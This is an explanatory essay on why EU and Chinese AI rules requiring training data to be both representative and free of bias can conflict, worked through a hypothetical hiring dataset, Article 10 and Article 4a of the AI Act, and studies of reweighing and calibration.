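# Why unbiased and representative training data can be conflicting legal targets

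## What "representative" and "unbiased" mean, and where they part

A machine-learning system learns patterns from its training data and applies them to new cases. New laws on artificial intelligence often require this data to be representative of the people the system will be used on. They also often require the data to be free of bias, or at least require the developer to have looked for bias and addressed any they found. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 includes both requirements for systems it classes as high-risk, such as recruitment software.

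The same work often makes a dataset both representative and unbiased. The two goals can conflict when past discrimination has left disparities in a population. A dataset that accurately reflects that population will include the disparities, and removing them means it no longer matches the population. How serious the conflict is depends partly on how the two words are defined, and neither has a settled definition. Meding (2025), in *It's complicated*, notes that the AI Act leaves "bias" undefined and that one survey of the technical literature sorts biases into 21 categories. Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, count "representative" among the field's "suitcase words", or words that carry several meanings.

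### How a model learns from records

Suppose a firm wants software to sort job applications. It has a file on 1,000 past applicants, of whom it hired 300 of the 600 men (50%) and 100 of the 400 women (25%). Each row describes one person. Most columns hold features, such as schooling and previous jobs, and one holds the label, "hired" or "rejected". Suppose also that the file includes every past applicant and that future applicants will resemble past ones, so the file matches the applicant pool exactly.

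Training starts from a formula with adjustable numbers. The program computes a score for each row, compares it with the label, and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the average error over the file. After many rounds, the formula reproduces the labels about as well as the features allow. It is then a model of the firm's past decisions, and the firm can run it on people who have not yet received a decision.

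Developers check the result on rows that they held back from training. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, describe the normal sequence as choosing a population, choosing features and labels, splitting the data, training on one part and testing on the other. But the test rows come from the same file as the training rows. If the firm's managers consistently erred in one direction, the test rows contain those errors too, and a model that repeats them scores high on accuracy. Chasalow and Levy make a related criticism of the word "generalises", which developers use when a model does well on held-back data, even though it may still fail in the setting where people will use it.

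The model can still learn the gap between 50% and 25% if the firm deletes the column for sex, because other columns may contain proxies. A proxy is a feature that reveals a protected characteristic without naming it. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) gives as examples the name on a CV and combinations of features such as a person's browsing history. In the firm's file, attendance at a women's college would be a proxy for sex.

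### Senses of "representative"

In 1895 the Norwegian statistician Anders Kiaer proposed that officials could study a country from a sample, which he called an "approximate miniature" of the population. Some colleagues thought the idea dangerous, but sampling became accepted, and the word "representative" spread with it. Its use grew so wide that William Kruskal and Frederick Mosteller wrote four papers in 1979 and 1980 on what people meant by it. *Representativeness of Surveys and its Analysis* (Ochsner, 2021), a guide for survey researchers, reviews the meanings they listed. One is plain praise, which Kruskal and Mosteller paraphrased as "Take my word, without evidence, that my sample will not lead you astray." Another is the typical case, as when a journalist picks one town to stand for a nation. Neither meaning helps much in assembling training data.

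In Kiaer's sense of a miniature, a sample is representative if each group has the same share of the sample as of the population. The firm's file qualifies because women make up 40% of the applicants and 40% of the rows. But a sample can't match the population in every respect. Ochsner repeats a calculation from the 1970s in which eight ordinary variables (sex, marital status, family size, region, type of city, occupation, education and income), each with a handful of values, produce 57,600 combinations, most of which would be empty in a normal sample. Somebody therefore has to choose in which respects the sample should match the population.

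Coverage requires members of every relevant group but, unlike a miniature, allows them in any proportion. A file with 500 men and 500 women covers the two sexes better than the firm's file does, but it is a worse miniature. *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* (Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard, 2022) treats this difference as the main divide. Data built for coverage usually depart from the population on purpose, and averages computed from them will differ from the population's. People who want a fair model often prefer coverage anyway, and most builders of datasets also seem to have it in mind. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard read the 108 papers that introduced new datasets in a dedicated track of NeurIPS 2021, a leading machine-learning conference. Of these, 66 appealed to coverage, 15 appealed to a miniature, and ten simply asserted that their data were representative.

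Survey statisticians often use "representative" to describe how a sample was drawn. A random sample gives every member of the population a known chance of selection, so hidden preferences don't affect who is included. Kruskal and Mosteller called this the absence of selective forces. Such a sample can still have different proportions from the population, by chance or by design. Since Jerzy Neyman's work in the 1930s, statisticians have deliberately oversampled small groups and then used weights to correct for this when estimating figures for the whole population. A disproportionate sample with known weights is therefore acceptable, which reduces the conflict between miniature and coverage. The firm's file contains all applicants, so there was no selection after people applied, but there may have been selection in who applied. Women who had heard that the firm rarely hires women, for example,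 may never have applied. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018) warn in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* that checking only the people a model scores can miss unfairness in how they came to be there.

People also call data representative when they contain enough cases of each group for the model to work well on it. Suresh and Guttag point out that if a group makes up 5% of the population, even a perfectly proportional sample will probably yield a less reliable model for that group, because training minimises the average error and the group's rows contribute little to it. Chasalow and Levy conclude that a proportionate match may at times "yield unfair representation". They cite researchers who use "representative" to mean that each subgroup of users has an equal number of rows, rather than a proportional number.

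Whichever sense is meant, data have to be representative of some population. *What does it mean to be "representative"?* (2022) defines a sample as representative when its results carry over to the target population, and adds that the claim is meaningless until someone names that population. The choice of reference population, the group the data are compared with, can change whether the same file counts as representative. The firm's file is 40% women, which matches its applicants. If half of the town's adults are women, the file has too few women compared with residents, and if women make up a quarter of the workers qualified for the job, it has too many compared with those workers.

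### Statistical bias and societal bias

The meanings of "bias" are easier to separate. Mitchell and colleagues use *statistical bias* for a systematic mismatch between the training data and the world as it currently is, and *societal bias* for objectionable social structures that the data record, perhaps with complete accuracy. (They note in a footnote that statisticians strictly apply the word to methods of estimation, not to data.) For example, arrest figures are a statistically biased measure of crime where police watch some neighbourhoods more closely than others. Measuring crime perfectly would remove that statistical bias, but they argue that the data would still contain societal bias, because crime rates, and even the definition of crime, reflect how a society has treated people.

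Statistical bias has two main sources. The first is sampling bias, which arises when some people were more likely than others to end up in the data. Suresh and Guttag treat it as a form of representation bias and give the example of datasets collected through smartphone apps, which underrepresent poorer and older people because they are less likely to own a smartphone. The second is measurement error, usually called label bias when it affects the outcome column and works against one group. For example, doctors have failed to diagnose conditions that show up as pain more often in women than in men, so diagnosis is a skewed proxy for having the condition. Ceccon and colleagues measure label bias as the share of a group's actual positives that are recorded as negatives.

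Historical bias is societal bias as it appears in a dataset. The data correctly record a real disparity that past or present injustice produced. According to Suresh and Guttag, this bias remains even when sampling and measurement are perfect. They give the example of image searches for "CEO". In 2018 women led 5% of the 500 largest American companies, and better data cannot settle whether 5% of the pictures should show women.

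Chasalow and Levy describe how American life insurers in the 1880s charged Black customers the standard premium but promised them only two-thirds of the standard benefit. The companies cited the 1870 census and other figures, which showed higher mortality among Black Americans, as one would expect so soon after slavery. Opponents won laws against the practice in several Northern states from 1884 onwards. They argued first that mortality could change, so figures from the slave era were a poor guide to a free future. A statistician could accept or reject this objection to the evidence after looking at newer figures. They also argued that equal treatment in insurance was a right whatever the figures showed, and better data have no bearing on that argument.

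### One file, two histories

The firm's file can illustrate either kind of bias, depending on facts that it does not contain.

In Case A, 300 men and 200 women were qualified, half of the applicants in each group. The firm hired all the qualified men but only half of the qualified women, so the other 100 qualified women carry the label "rejected". This is label bias, and it is severe by the standard of Ceccon and colleagues because half of the women who should have positive labels have negative ones.

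In Case B, the job requires a licence. Half of the men but only a quarter of the women held it, because the schools that train for it had long refused to admit women. The firm hired every licence holder who applied, 300 men and 100 women, and nobody else. Every label is correct, but this is historical bias because the injustice happened earlier, when the schools excluded women.

| | Case A | Case B |
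|---|---|---|
| Qualified men | 300 of 600 | 300 of 600 |
| Qualified women | 200 of 400 | 100 of 400 |
| Men hired | 300 | 300 |
| Women hired | 100 | 100 |
| Qualified women rejected | 100 | 0 |

Only the two rows on hiring appear in the firm's file, and they are the same in both cases. As long as the firm hires nobody unqualified, the share of women it hires equals the share who are qualified multiplied by the share of qualified women it accepts. That comes to 25% whether half the women are qualified and the firm accepts half of those, as in Case A, or a quarter are qualified and the firm accepts them all, as in Case B. In a mixture of the two, where 160 women are qualified and the firm turns away 60 of them, the file would also show 100 women hired. A model trained on these rows would be the same in every case, because training uses only the rows.

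More columns would help up to a point. In Case B, a column for licences would show that the firm had turned away no licence holder, but not why so few women held a licence or whether the work needs one. The firm can't settle the matter by looking at later job performance either, because it only saw how the people it hired performed. Mitchell and colleagues describe the same problem, known as selective labels, in lending, where a bank doesn't find out whether the people it refused would have repaid.

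In practice, people often fill the gap with an assumption. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) defines historical bias as a dependence between a relevant variable and a sensitive characteristic where "in principle" there should be none, so anyone who diagnoses it must already have a view of how things ought to be. Researchers have named the competing assumptions. Under "what you see is what you get", the difference between 50% and 25% is a real difference between the groups and a legitimate ground for unequal results. Under "we are all equal", the groups have the same actual ability, so the difference must come from how the data were recorded, which is Case A. In a variant of that view, people are equal in potential. On this view, fewer women do hold the licence today, but the shortfall is still a wrong, which is Case B.

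The choice matters because the repairs differ. In Case A, an auditor who reviewed the rejected applications could correct 100 labels, and the file would then correctly show 200 of 400 women as qualified. It would no longer match the firm's record of its own decisions, but nobody who wants to find capable staff has a reason to preserve that record. If the file is meant to represent applicants' ability to do the job, the original was never representative, and correcting it makes it both fairer and more accurate.

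In Case B, the two legal conditions conflict, and no such correction can satisfy both. To bring the women's figure up to 50%, a developer would have to mark 100 unlicensed women as licensed, or change the mix of rows so that licensed women count for more than their real share. Either way, the file would no longer match the applicant pool on licensing, which is what the job depends on. If the developer leaves the file alone, it will still represent the pool accurately, but the model will go on recommending women at half the rate of men for as long as the effects of the schools' old rule last. Because the rows are the same in both cases, a developer can easily apply the wrong remedy. Mistaking Case A for Case B leaves 100 unjust rejections in place, and the opposite mistake puts 100 false entries into the data.

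### When more data is the answer

Case C has a different fault, sampling bias, and correcting it serves both aims. Suppose that half of each group was qualified and that the firm hired every qualified applicant, 300 men and 200 women. However, the personnel office kept only the applications that arrived online, and most women had applied on paper, so the file has 600 men and 40 women. With so few women in the file, the model has little evidence about which features indicate that a woman is qualified, and it will probably make more mistakes about women than about men. Restoring the 360 missing rows makes the file match the pool and makes the model fairer.

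Suresh and Guttag contrast this case with one like Case A in a story about two engineers. One builds a smile detector, notices that it misses more smiles on women's faces, and collects many more pictures of women, which reduces the problem. Her colleague trains a model on job candidates' files and ratings by human assessors. It rates few women as suitable, so he also collects many more women's files, but this doesn't help because the problem is in the ratings and the new files have the same kind of ratings. Similarly, if the firm in Case A gathered ten times as many women's applications, all judged by the same managers, it would have 4,000 rows with 1,000 hires, and the hire rate would still be 25%.

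Suresh and Guttag explain the difference by dividing the making of a dataset into separate steps. Sampling determines who is included, and measurement determines what is recorded about them. Collecting a larger sample doesn't fix faulty measurement. It doesn't fix historical bias either, because a larger sample of an unjust situation only describes that situation more precisely. If a legal duty to make data "more representative" means collecting more of the missing people, it is therefore a good remedy for Case C but nearly useless for the other two.

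### Discrimination in law and three measures of fairness

The terms of discrimination law concern how people fare more than how data look. Direct discrimination means treating a person less favourably because of a protected characteristic such as sex or ethnic origin. Meding stresses that under EU law it need not be intentional. Indirect discrimination means applying a neutral rule that puts a protected group at a disadvantage, unless whoever applies the rule can justify it by a legitimate aim and appropriate means. The nearest American terms are disparate treatment and disparate impact. If the managers in Case A marked women down for being women, that was direct discrimination. The licence requirement in Case B is neutral but excludes three-quarters of the women and half of the men, so its lawfulness depends on whether the job needs the licence.

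Three numerical measures of fairness are common in computer science. Demographic parity requires equal selection rates across groups. Equal opportunity requires that qualified people have the same chance of selection in every group. Predictive parity requires that the share of selected people who are truly qualified be the same in each group. Applying these measures also requires the idea of a base rate, the share of a group that truly has the outcome in question. Here the outcome is being qualified, and the base rate is 50% for both groups in Case A, but 50% for men and 25% for women in Case B.

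The firm's record fails demographic parity in both cases, at 50% against 25%, which anyone can calculate from the file. It meets predictive parity in both because everyone the firm hired was qualified. This is a little disconcerting in Case A, where the firm passes despite having turned away 100 qualified women. Of these measures, only equal opportunity distinguishes the two cases. The firm accepted every qualified man in both, but it accepted only half of the qualified women in Case A and all of them in Case B. To calculate that figure, however, an auditor must know which of the rejected women were qualified, and the file does not show this.

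## What the laws ask of training data

The AI Act regulates training data mainly through Article 10, which covers only high-risk systems. These either form part of certain regulated products, such as medical devices, or serve listed uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and law enforcement. The European Commission estimated in 2021 that they make up 5% to 15% of all AI systems. Most of the duties fall on the provider, the organisation that develops a system and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. An organisation that uses a system is a deployer. The firm with the 1,000 hiring records would be both provider and deployer if it built its own software.

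*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. It postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems and moved the rules on sensitive data out of Article 10, but did not change the clauses on bias and representativeness.

### The duties in Article 10

Paragraph 2 lists practices that a provider must follow in managing its training, validation and testing data. In the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, point (f) requires the provider to examine the data for "possible biases" that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. It gives special weight to cases where a system's outputs become its later inputs. For example, if the firm retrained its model every year on the model's own choices, the women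 it rejected one year would count as evidence the next year that women are unsuitable. Point (g) requires "appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate" the biases identified.

The Act does not define bias, and nowhere does it require data to be free of it. As a description of what the Act requires, "unbiased" is shorthand for the duties in points (f) and (g) to look for certain biases and take appropriate measures against them. Even Article 15(4), a stricter clause for systems that keep learning after release, only requires providers to "eliminate or reduce as far as possible" the risk that biased outputs feed back into the system.

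Van Bekkum (2025), in *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems*, concludes that providers must correct biases as well as detect them, but that the Act does not specify which ones. He gives three examples of what could currently count as bias: a calculation error like the one that distorted the results of a state election in Saxony, a dataset with too many men, and a dating app with few users of some ethnicities. Meding borrows a definition of bias that the Commission used in 2021, "systematic and repeatable errors in a computer system that create unfair outcomes". This fits Case A, where the firm wrongly rejected 100 qualified women, but hardly fits Case B, where fewer women held the licence and every label is correct. Meding also thinks the legislators mainly had the diversity of training data in mind, which comes closest to Case C and its missing paper applications.

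Point (f) also requires the provider to predict which biases are *likely* to lead to discrimination. Meding doubts that anyone can do this reliably for large models, whose individual outputs are very hard to predict. The provider examines the data that go into a system, but the usual measures of fairness, such as demographic parity, apply to the system's decisions. General discrimination law still governs those decisions for most high-risk systems, so the firm could carry out every practice in Article 10 and still lose a case brought by a woman it turned down.

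Paragraph 3 requires datasets to be relevant and "sufficiently representative" for the system's intended purpose, and complete and free of errors "to the best extent possible". They must also have "appropriate statistical properties", where applicable for the people whom the system will assess. This last phrase partly settles the reference population, which for the firm suggests future applicants rather than the town's residents or everyone qualified for the job. The firm's future applicants resemble its past ones, so the file's share of women meets this standard. The paragraph does not specify whether groups must appear in their true proportions or whether coverage of each group is enough, and "appropriate" could mean either. A provider may also combine several datasets to meet the requirement.

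Under paragraph 4, the data must take account of the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting of use, as far as the intended purpose requires. If the firm in Case B sold its model to an employer in a country whose schools had always admitted women, the file would be a poor match for that country, because it records the effects of a rule that never existed there. For use in the firm's own town, the same paragraph favours data that reflect local conditions, including the shortage of licensed women.

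Two less-discussed points in paragraph 2 also bear directly on the firm's problem. Point (d) requires providers to state their assumptions about what the data are "supposed to measure and represent". The firm would have to decide whether its "hired" column represents its managers' decisions or applicants' ability to do the job. Point (h) requires providers to identify gaps in the data that prevent compliance, and ways to address them. The firm's file does not show which of the rejected women were qualified, and a review of the old applications could fill much of that gap. A firm that took both points seriously would therefore collect the facts that distinguish Case A from Case B.

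### How the wording changed

The Commission's original proposal of April 2021 required data to be "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete", without the later qualifiers "sufficiently" and "to the best extent possible". Critics soon objected that nobody could comply. *Challenges of Enforcing Regulations in Artificial Intelligence Act* (Liza, 2022) quoted a complaint from medical robotics, where datasets would have to account for rare events, unusual anatomy and rare diseases, that "it is not presently known how to fulfill the bill".

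The draft required a prior assessment of how much data a system needed. But there is no theory for calculating in advance how many examples a deep-learning model needs to work well on new cases, so developers rely on rules of thumb and trial and error. Liza argues that without a way to calculate the right amount, nobody can verify that a dataset is complete. "Free of errors" is also hard to apply, because many models learn from huge collections of text or images that no person has labelled, and it is unclear what would count as an error in them. Without an agreed way to measure these qualities, any provider could claim to have achieved them.

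The argument is strongest for large, unlabelled collections and weaker for a file like the firm's, where a reviewer could check 1,000 labels by hand. A reasonable estimate may still be possible without an exact formula. The legislators nevertheless conceded the main point. The final text softened the demands on representativeness, errors and completeness, and changed the "prior assessment" of quantity to an "assessment". The summary at the top of the European Commission's page still uses the old wording, describing the required datasets as "relevant, representative, and free of errors", although the Commission adds that its summaries are not legally binding.

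On bias, the 2021 draft required only an "examination in view of possible biases". The legislators later added the list of harms in point (f) and the duty to mitigate in point (g). Over three years of drafting, they made the bias requirements stricter while loosening the demand for representative data, but they added no rule for cases where the two conflict.

### Historical data in recital 67

The recitals at the start of an EU law explain its aims but are not binding by themselves. *Recital 67* (as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya) accompanies Article 10. It warns that biases can be inherent in datasets, "especially when historical data is being used", and that a system's results can then "perpetuate and amplify existing discrimination", particularly against vulnerable groups such as ethnic minorities.

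"Historical data" is a broader term than "historical bias". It covers any old records, including those in Case A, where the labels are faulty. Under the recital, labels are among the things that should be as free of errors as possible. But the recital's concern about perpetuating discrimination also fits Case B, since a model trained on accurate records can prolong the effects of the schools' old rule. The recital is therefore decent evidence that the legislators did not mean "bias" to cover only mistakes and missing groups.

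Nothing in the recital suggests that its drafters expected a conflict. A single sentence requires appropriate statistical properties for the groups concerned "with specific attention to the mitigation of possible biases", as though mitigation were part of getting the statistics right. That is true in Cases A and C, but in Case B the statistics are already right and mitigation would change them.

The recital does resolve the tension between accuracy and privacy. Some privacy techniques deliberately make records inaccurate by adding random noise, so that outsiders cannot recover anyone's details. According to the recital, the demand for complete and error-free data should not prevent the use of such techniques. The drafters included no similar sentence about corrections for bias.

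### Which duty gives way

No court has had to rank the duties in Article 10, because they do not yet apply. At least three readings are open.

The provisions could be read to put representativeness first. The textual argument for this reading is that paragraph 3 describes what datasets "shall be", while point (g) requires only "appropriate" measures, and a measure that makes the data unfit for their purpose is arguably not appropriate. In Case A this reading does not harm the women, provided the file is meant to represent applicants' ability, because the 100 wrong rejections are then errors that paragraph 3 requires the firm to remove as far as it can. In Case B the firm would leave the file unchanged, and the gap in recommendations would remain. The weakness of this reading is that point (g) would then do little about accurate records of past injustice, which recital 67 appears to cover.

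Now suppose mitigation prevails. This view has support because point (f) refers to fundamental rights and to discrimination that other EU laws prohibit, and a rule about data quality is a weak ground for overriding either. The word "sufficiently" also allows some departure from the population. The result in Case A is the same as before. The result in Case B depends on whether the gap counts as a bias under point (f). If the job needs the licence, the requirement is justified and there is no indirect discrimination. A provider would then have to rely on the vaguer phrase about a "negative impact on fundamental rights", which include equality between women and men. If the job does not need the licence, the requirement is probably unlawful, and the obvious remedy is to drop it, which involves no change to the records of who holds a licence.

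Even if mitigation takes priority in Case B, the firm could not mark unlicensed women as licensed, because paragraph 3 requires data to be as free of errors as possible. Giving licensed women's rows more weight in training would not falsify any entry. EU law also limits how far an employer may go in favouring an underrepresented sex.

On a third reading, the answer depends on the intended purpose, a phrase that appears in paragraphs 2, 3 and 4 of Article 10. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, defines it as the use that the provider intends, including "the specific context and conditions of use", as the provider describes it in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation.

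In Case A, the labels are wrong if the purpose is to find people who can do the job, but right if it is to predict whom the managers would choose. Stating the second purpose would not help the firm, because point (f) covers biases according to their likely effects, and a model that copies managers who mark women down is likely to discriminate whatever purpose the firm documents. In Case B, the same 1,000 rows suit a firm that needs licensed staff next month but not one choosing people for a paid course leading to the licence, since it makes little sense to select trainees by whether they already hold one.

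The wording of Article 10 best supports this reading, because the reading relies on a test that the article states repeatedly. A drawback is that the provider writes the purpose and so has some control over the standard it must meet. The reading also leaves part of Case B undecided. Where the firm is filling licensed posts, its data fit the purpose, but the gap between men and women remains. Point (g) then requires more only if that gap amounts to prohibited discrimination or harms a fundamental right, and Article 10 leaves both questions to other laws. European standards bodies are drafting technical standards that may narrow the choice.

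### Sensitive data and Article 4a

Checking whether a system disadvantages a group requires knowing who belongs to it. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, in principle forbids the use of special categories of personal data, such as data on ethnicity, health and religion. Van Bekkum compares these categories with the six characteristics that the EU's discrimination directives protect. Four of the six are special categories (disability, religion or belief, racial or ethnic origin, and sexual orientation), but age and sex are not. A firm can therefore compare its treatment of men and women without special permission, but not its treatment of ethnic groups.

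Van Bekkum illustrates the difficulty with an example adapted from an audit of the Dutch agency that pays student grants. Students who live with their parents receive less, so the agency looks for those who falsely claim to have moved out. Its system uses type of education, age and distance from the parents' home, any of which could be a proxy for ethnicity, alone or in combination. To find out, the agency has to compare them with the students' ethnicity. It could ask students for explicit consent, but van Bekkum expects valid consent to be hard to obtain where one side has much more power than the other.

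The Act of 2024 therefore included an exception, Article 10(5), for providers of high-risk systems. In 2026 the European Union replaced it with a new Article 4a, which keeps the same six conditions. Such a provider may use special categories of data only as far as is "strictly necessary" for the duties in points (f) and (g), and only if:

- other data, including synthetic data (artificial records that imitate real ones) or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively;
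- it limits re-use of the data and applies state-of-the-art security and privacy measures, including pseudonymisation;
- it controls and documents access, so that only authorised people with a duty of confidentiality can see the data;
- no other party receives the data or gains access to them;
- it deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first;
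- its records explain why it strictly needed the data and why other data would not have served.

Van Bekkum points out that a provider usually needs a sample of real sensitive data to make synthetic records that resemble the population, so it may need the exception even if it uses synthetic data. He also expects "strictly necessary" to be hard to satisfy. In the case law of the EU's Court of Justice, a measure is necessary only if no less intrusive one would achieve the aim, and strict necessity requires a precisely defined aim. A provider must therefore specify which biases it is looking for and how finding them would help to prevent discrimination, although the Act leaves the link between bias and discrimination unclear. If a sample of the records is enough to detect those biases, the provider should not collect sensitive data on everyone.

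Article 4a covers more groups than the old exception did. Its second paragraph extends the permission, under the same conditions, to deployers of high-risk systems and to providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models. Van Bekkum had criticised the old rule for leaving these groups out. A provider that rents its software to many customers may know little about how each of them uses it, and it could not pass sensitive data on to those customers. He also mentions Breeze, a Dutch dating app that the Netherlands' human rights institute had told to adjust its algorithm to prevent discrimination. Dating apps are not high-risk systems, so Breeze's developer could not use the exception.

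The second paragraph of Article 4a expressly creates no obligation to detect or correct bias. A company like Breeze may now collect ethnicity data to test its app if it meets the conditions, but the article does not require it to run such tests. The duties in points (f) and (g) still bind only providers of high-risk systems.

This statement answers one of several objections to the draft. The original version was the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025). In January 2026 it drew a joint response from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions. *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026) supports the extension in principle but calls for tighter limits.

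| | European Commission, November 2025 | EDPB and EDPS, January 2026 | Final text, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test for providers of high-risk systems | "Necessary" | "Strictly necessary", as before | "Strictly necessary" |
| Test for everyone else | "Necessary and proportionate" | "Strictly necessary" | "Strictly necessary" |
| Reach beyond high-risk systems | All AI systems and models | Only where the risk from bias is sufficiently serious | All AI systems and models, for biases likely to cause the harms in Article 10(2)(f) |
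| Examples of such systems | None | Add some in a recital | Tools that score applications for public permits or licences |
| Duty to look for bias | Unclear | Make the intention clear | No duty |

The final text adopts most of the authorities' points. The main exception is that it does not require the expected harm to be grave, although it does limit the permission to biases that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to prohibited discrimination.

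The absence of a duty may also cause a problem under the GDPR. Even when an exception for special categories applies, every use of personal data needs a legal ground under Article 6. For high-risk systems, van Bekkum considers a legal obligation the most plausible ground, since Article 10 of the AI Act requires providers to look for bias. Those who rely on the extension have no such obligation, so a private company would probably have to claim a legitimate interest instead. People can object to the use of their data on that ground, and van Bekkum warns that if too many do, the remaining data may no longer be representative.

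### When the duties begin

The high-risk rules, including Article 10, were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for listed uses such as recruitment. Technical standards and national authorities were not ready in time, so the European Union postponed the rules to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It chose these fixed dates over the European Commission's proposal to link the start to the availability of standards. Article 4a already applies, so that providers can lawfully look for bias while they prepare.

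If a provider lawfully places a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date, the Act's duties apply to that system only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The provider may also keep selling new copies of the same model. A recruitment tool released in November 2027 could therefore stay on sale for years without having to meet Article 10, as long as its design doesn't change significantly. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

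### China's interim measures

China combined similar demands in its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other agencies issued in July 2023. The measures took effect on 15 August 2023 and have no expiry date. They cover services that generate text, images and other content for the public in mainland China, so they would not cover the firm's software for sorting applications.

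Article 7 of the measures requires providers to take effective steps to improve the truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity of their training data. Article 4 requires them to take effective steps to prevent discrimination on grounds such as ethnicity, belief, sex, age, occupation and health at several stages, including the selection of training data. The Article 7 requirement became weaker during drafting, as the EU's did. A version published for comment in April 2023 would have made providers guarantee the four qualities, while the final version requires only steps to improve them.

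The Chinese measures do not use the word "representative". Their requirements of truth and accuracy are close to the idea of matching the world, and diversity is closer to coverage. If a provider's training texts accurately describe a profession with few women in it, a model that learns from them may treat the profession as one for men. The firm in Case B faces the same difficulty. The measures require both accuracy and the prevention of discrimination, without ranking one above the other.

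## The case for data that match the world as it is

On one view, the firm in Case B should not change its file. Fewer women than men hold the licence, the software has to work on the people who actually apply, and the training data are the wrong place to make up for the schools' old rule. People who hold this view object only to changing records that are true. They would correct the 100 wrong rejections in Case A and restore the missing paper applications in Case C, since both repairs make the file more accurate.

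### Matching the file to future applicants

Suppose the firm's model gives each applicant a probability of holding the licence. These probabilities are calibrated if about 30% of the applicants with a score of 30% hold it, and likewise for other scores. The model learns them from how often similar people in the file hold the licence. They stay calibrated for new applicants only if licence holders are about as common among them and holding the licence has the same relation to the features. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) describes a tool for predicting reoffending that its developers built from the records of 452 defendants in Ohio. Jurisdictions across the United States now use the tool, and it may estimate risk poorly wherever defendants differ from those in Ohio.

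A developer who changes the mix on purpose creates the same kind of mismatch. Reweighing, a common correction, gives records different weights in training so that the outcome no longer depends on sex. In Case B, the overall share of licence holders stays at 40% (400 of 1,000), and the share within each sex becomes 40% too.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| True share with a licence | 50% (300 of 600) | 25% (100 of 400) |
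| Share after reweighing | 40% (240 of 600) | 40% (160 of 400) |
| Error in the expected number | 60 too few | 60 too many |

The two errors cancel out across the whole pool, where the model predicts 400 licence holders and there are 400. Checking men and women separately would reveal the problem. If sex were the only information the model had about the applicants, it would score everyone at 40%, but half of the men and only a quarter of the women would hold a licence.

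Reweighing also changes individual scores if the model can infer sex from the other columns. It cuts men's odds of holding a licence by a third, from 1:1 to 2:3, and doubles women's, from 1:3 to 2:3. An ideal model would apply the same factors to each person's odds. A man whose schooling and previous jobs give him a true chance of 60% would get a score of 50%, and a woman with a true chance of 40% would get 57%. She would rank above him, although he is more likely to hold the licence. This distortion wouldn't occur if the file had a column for the licence, because the model could use that column directly, but models are usually built to estimate something the data don't record.

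Most measurements of this effect come from a related problem. When an outcome such as fraud or a disease is rare, developers often add or remove training rows to make it more common in the data. *Tipping the Balance* (2026) re-evaluated a range of published clinical prediction tasks and found that these corrections commonly made the predicted probabilities worse, even where the models became no better at telling patients with the outcome from those without it. It gives the same explanation as above, that the model learns its probabilities from an altered rate.

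*SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about SMOTE, a technique that creates artificial examples of the rarer outcome by blending real ones. The paper also estimates that 37% of SMOTE applications alter the whole dataset before setting aside the test rows. In those cases the test rows don't match the world either, so testing can't reveal the damage.

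The size of the damage depends on the method. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) compared several corrections on five datasets and found that SMOTE did little harm to calibration, and its other benefits usually outweighed that harm. Randomly discarding rows with the more common outcome did serious harm, which grew steeply as the other outcome became rarer. These studies balance outcomes rather than groups. Making a rare disease more common in the data shifts everyone's odds in the same direction, which in principle preserves the ranking of patients, but reweighing by sex shifts men and women in opposite directions, so in Case B it changes who ranks first.

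### When equal results harm the group they should protect

Corbett-Davies and Goel later expanded their work with three co-authors. In the longer version, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) argue that ignoring or overriding true differences between groups often hurts the disadvantaged group. Their best-known example is COMPAS, a score that American courts use to judge whether a defendant will reoffend, and which does not take sex into account. Among defendants in Broward County, Florida, who scored seven, about 65% of the men reoffended but only about 55% of the women, which was about the same rate as for men who scored five.

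A judge who treats men and women with the same risk score alike therefore holds women to a stricter standard. If the score took sex into account, courts could detain fewer people, especially women, without reducing public safety. Wisconsin uses separate tools for men and women, and its Supreme Court accepted this in 2016, reasoning that it promotes accuracy.

Reweighing alters records, whereas COMPAS leaves out the column for sex, but the result can be the same. If a developer equalised the reoffending rates of men and women in the training file, the model could not learn that women reoffend less than men with similar histories. The COMPAS example also shows a tension between asking for representative data and asking for models that ignore sex. If sex added no information once the other features were known, a developer with enough records could train the model just as well on men alone. Data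 on women matter most when sex does add information, but a sex-blind model discards that information.

Requiring equal outcomes across groups can do similar harm. A diabetes test is worth taking if the chance of having the disease, multiplied by the benefit of early treatment, exceeds the cost of the test, so doctors should test everyone above a certain risk. Corbett-Davies and colleagues use a published threshold of 1.5%, which 81% of Asian Americans and 69% of white Americans exceed. The shares differ because diabetes is more common among Asian Americans (11% against 9%). To reach demographic parity, with 75% of each group tested, doctors would have to raise the threshold to 2.2% for Asian Americans and lower it to 1% for white Americans. Some Asian Americans who should be tested would then miss the test, and some white Americans would take one they didn't need.

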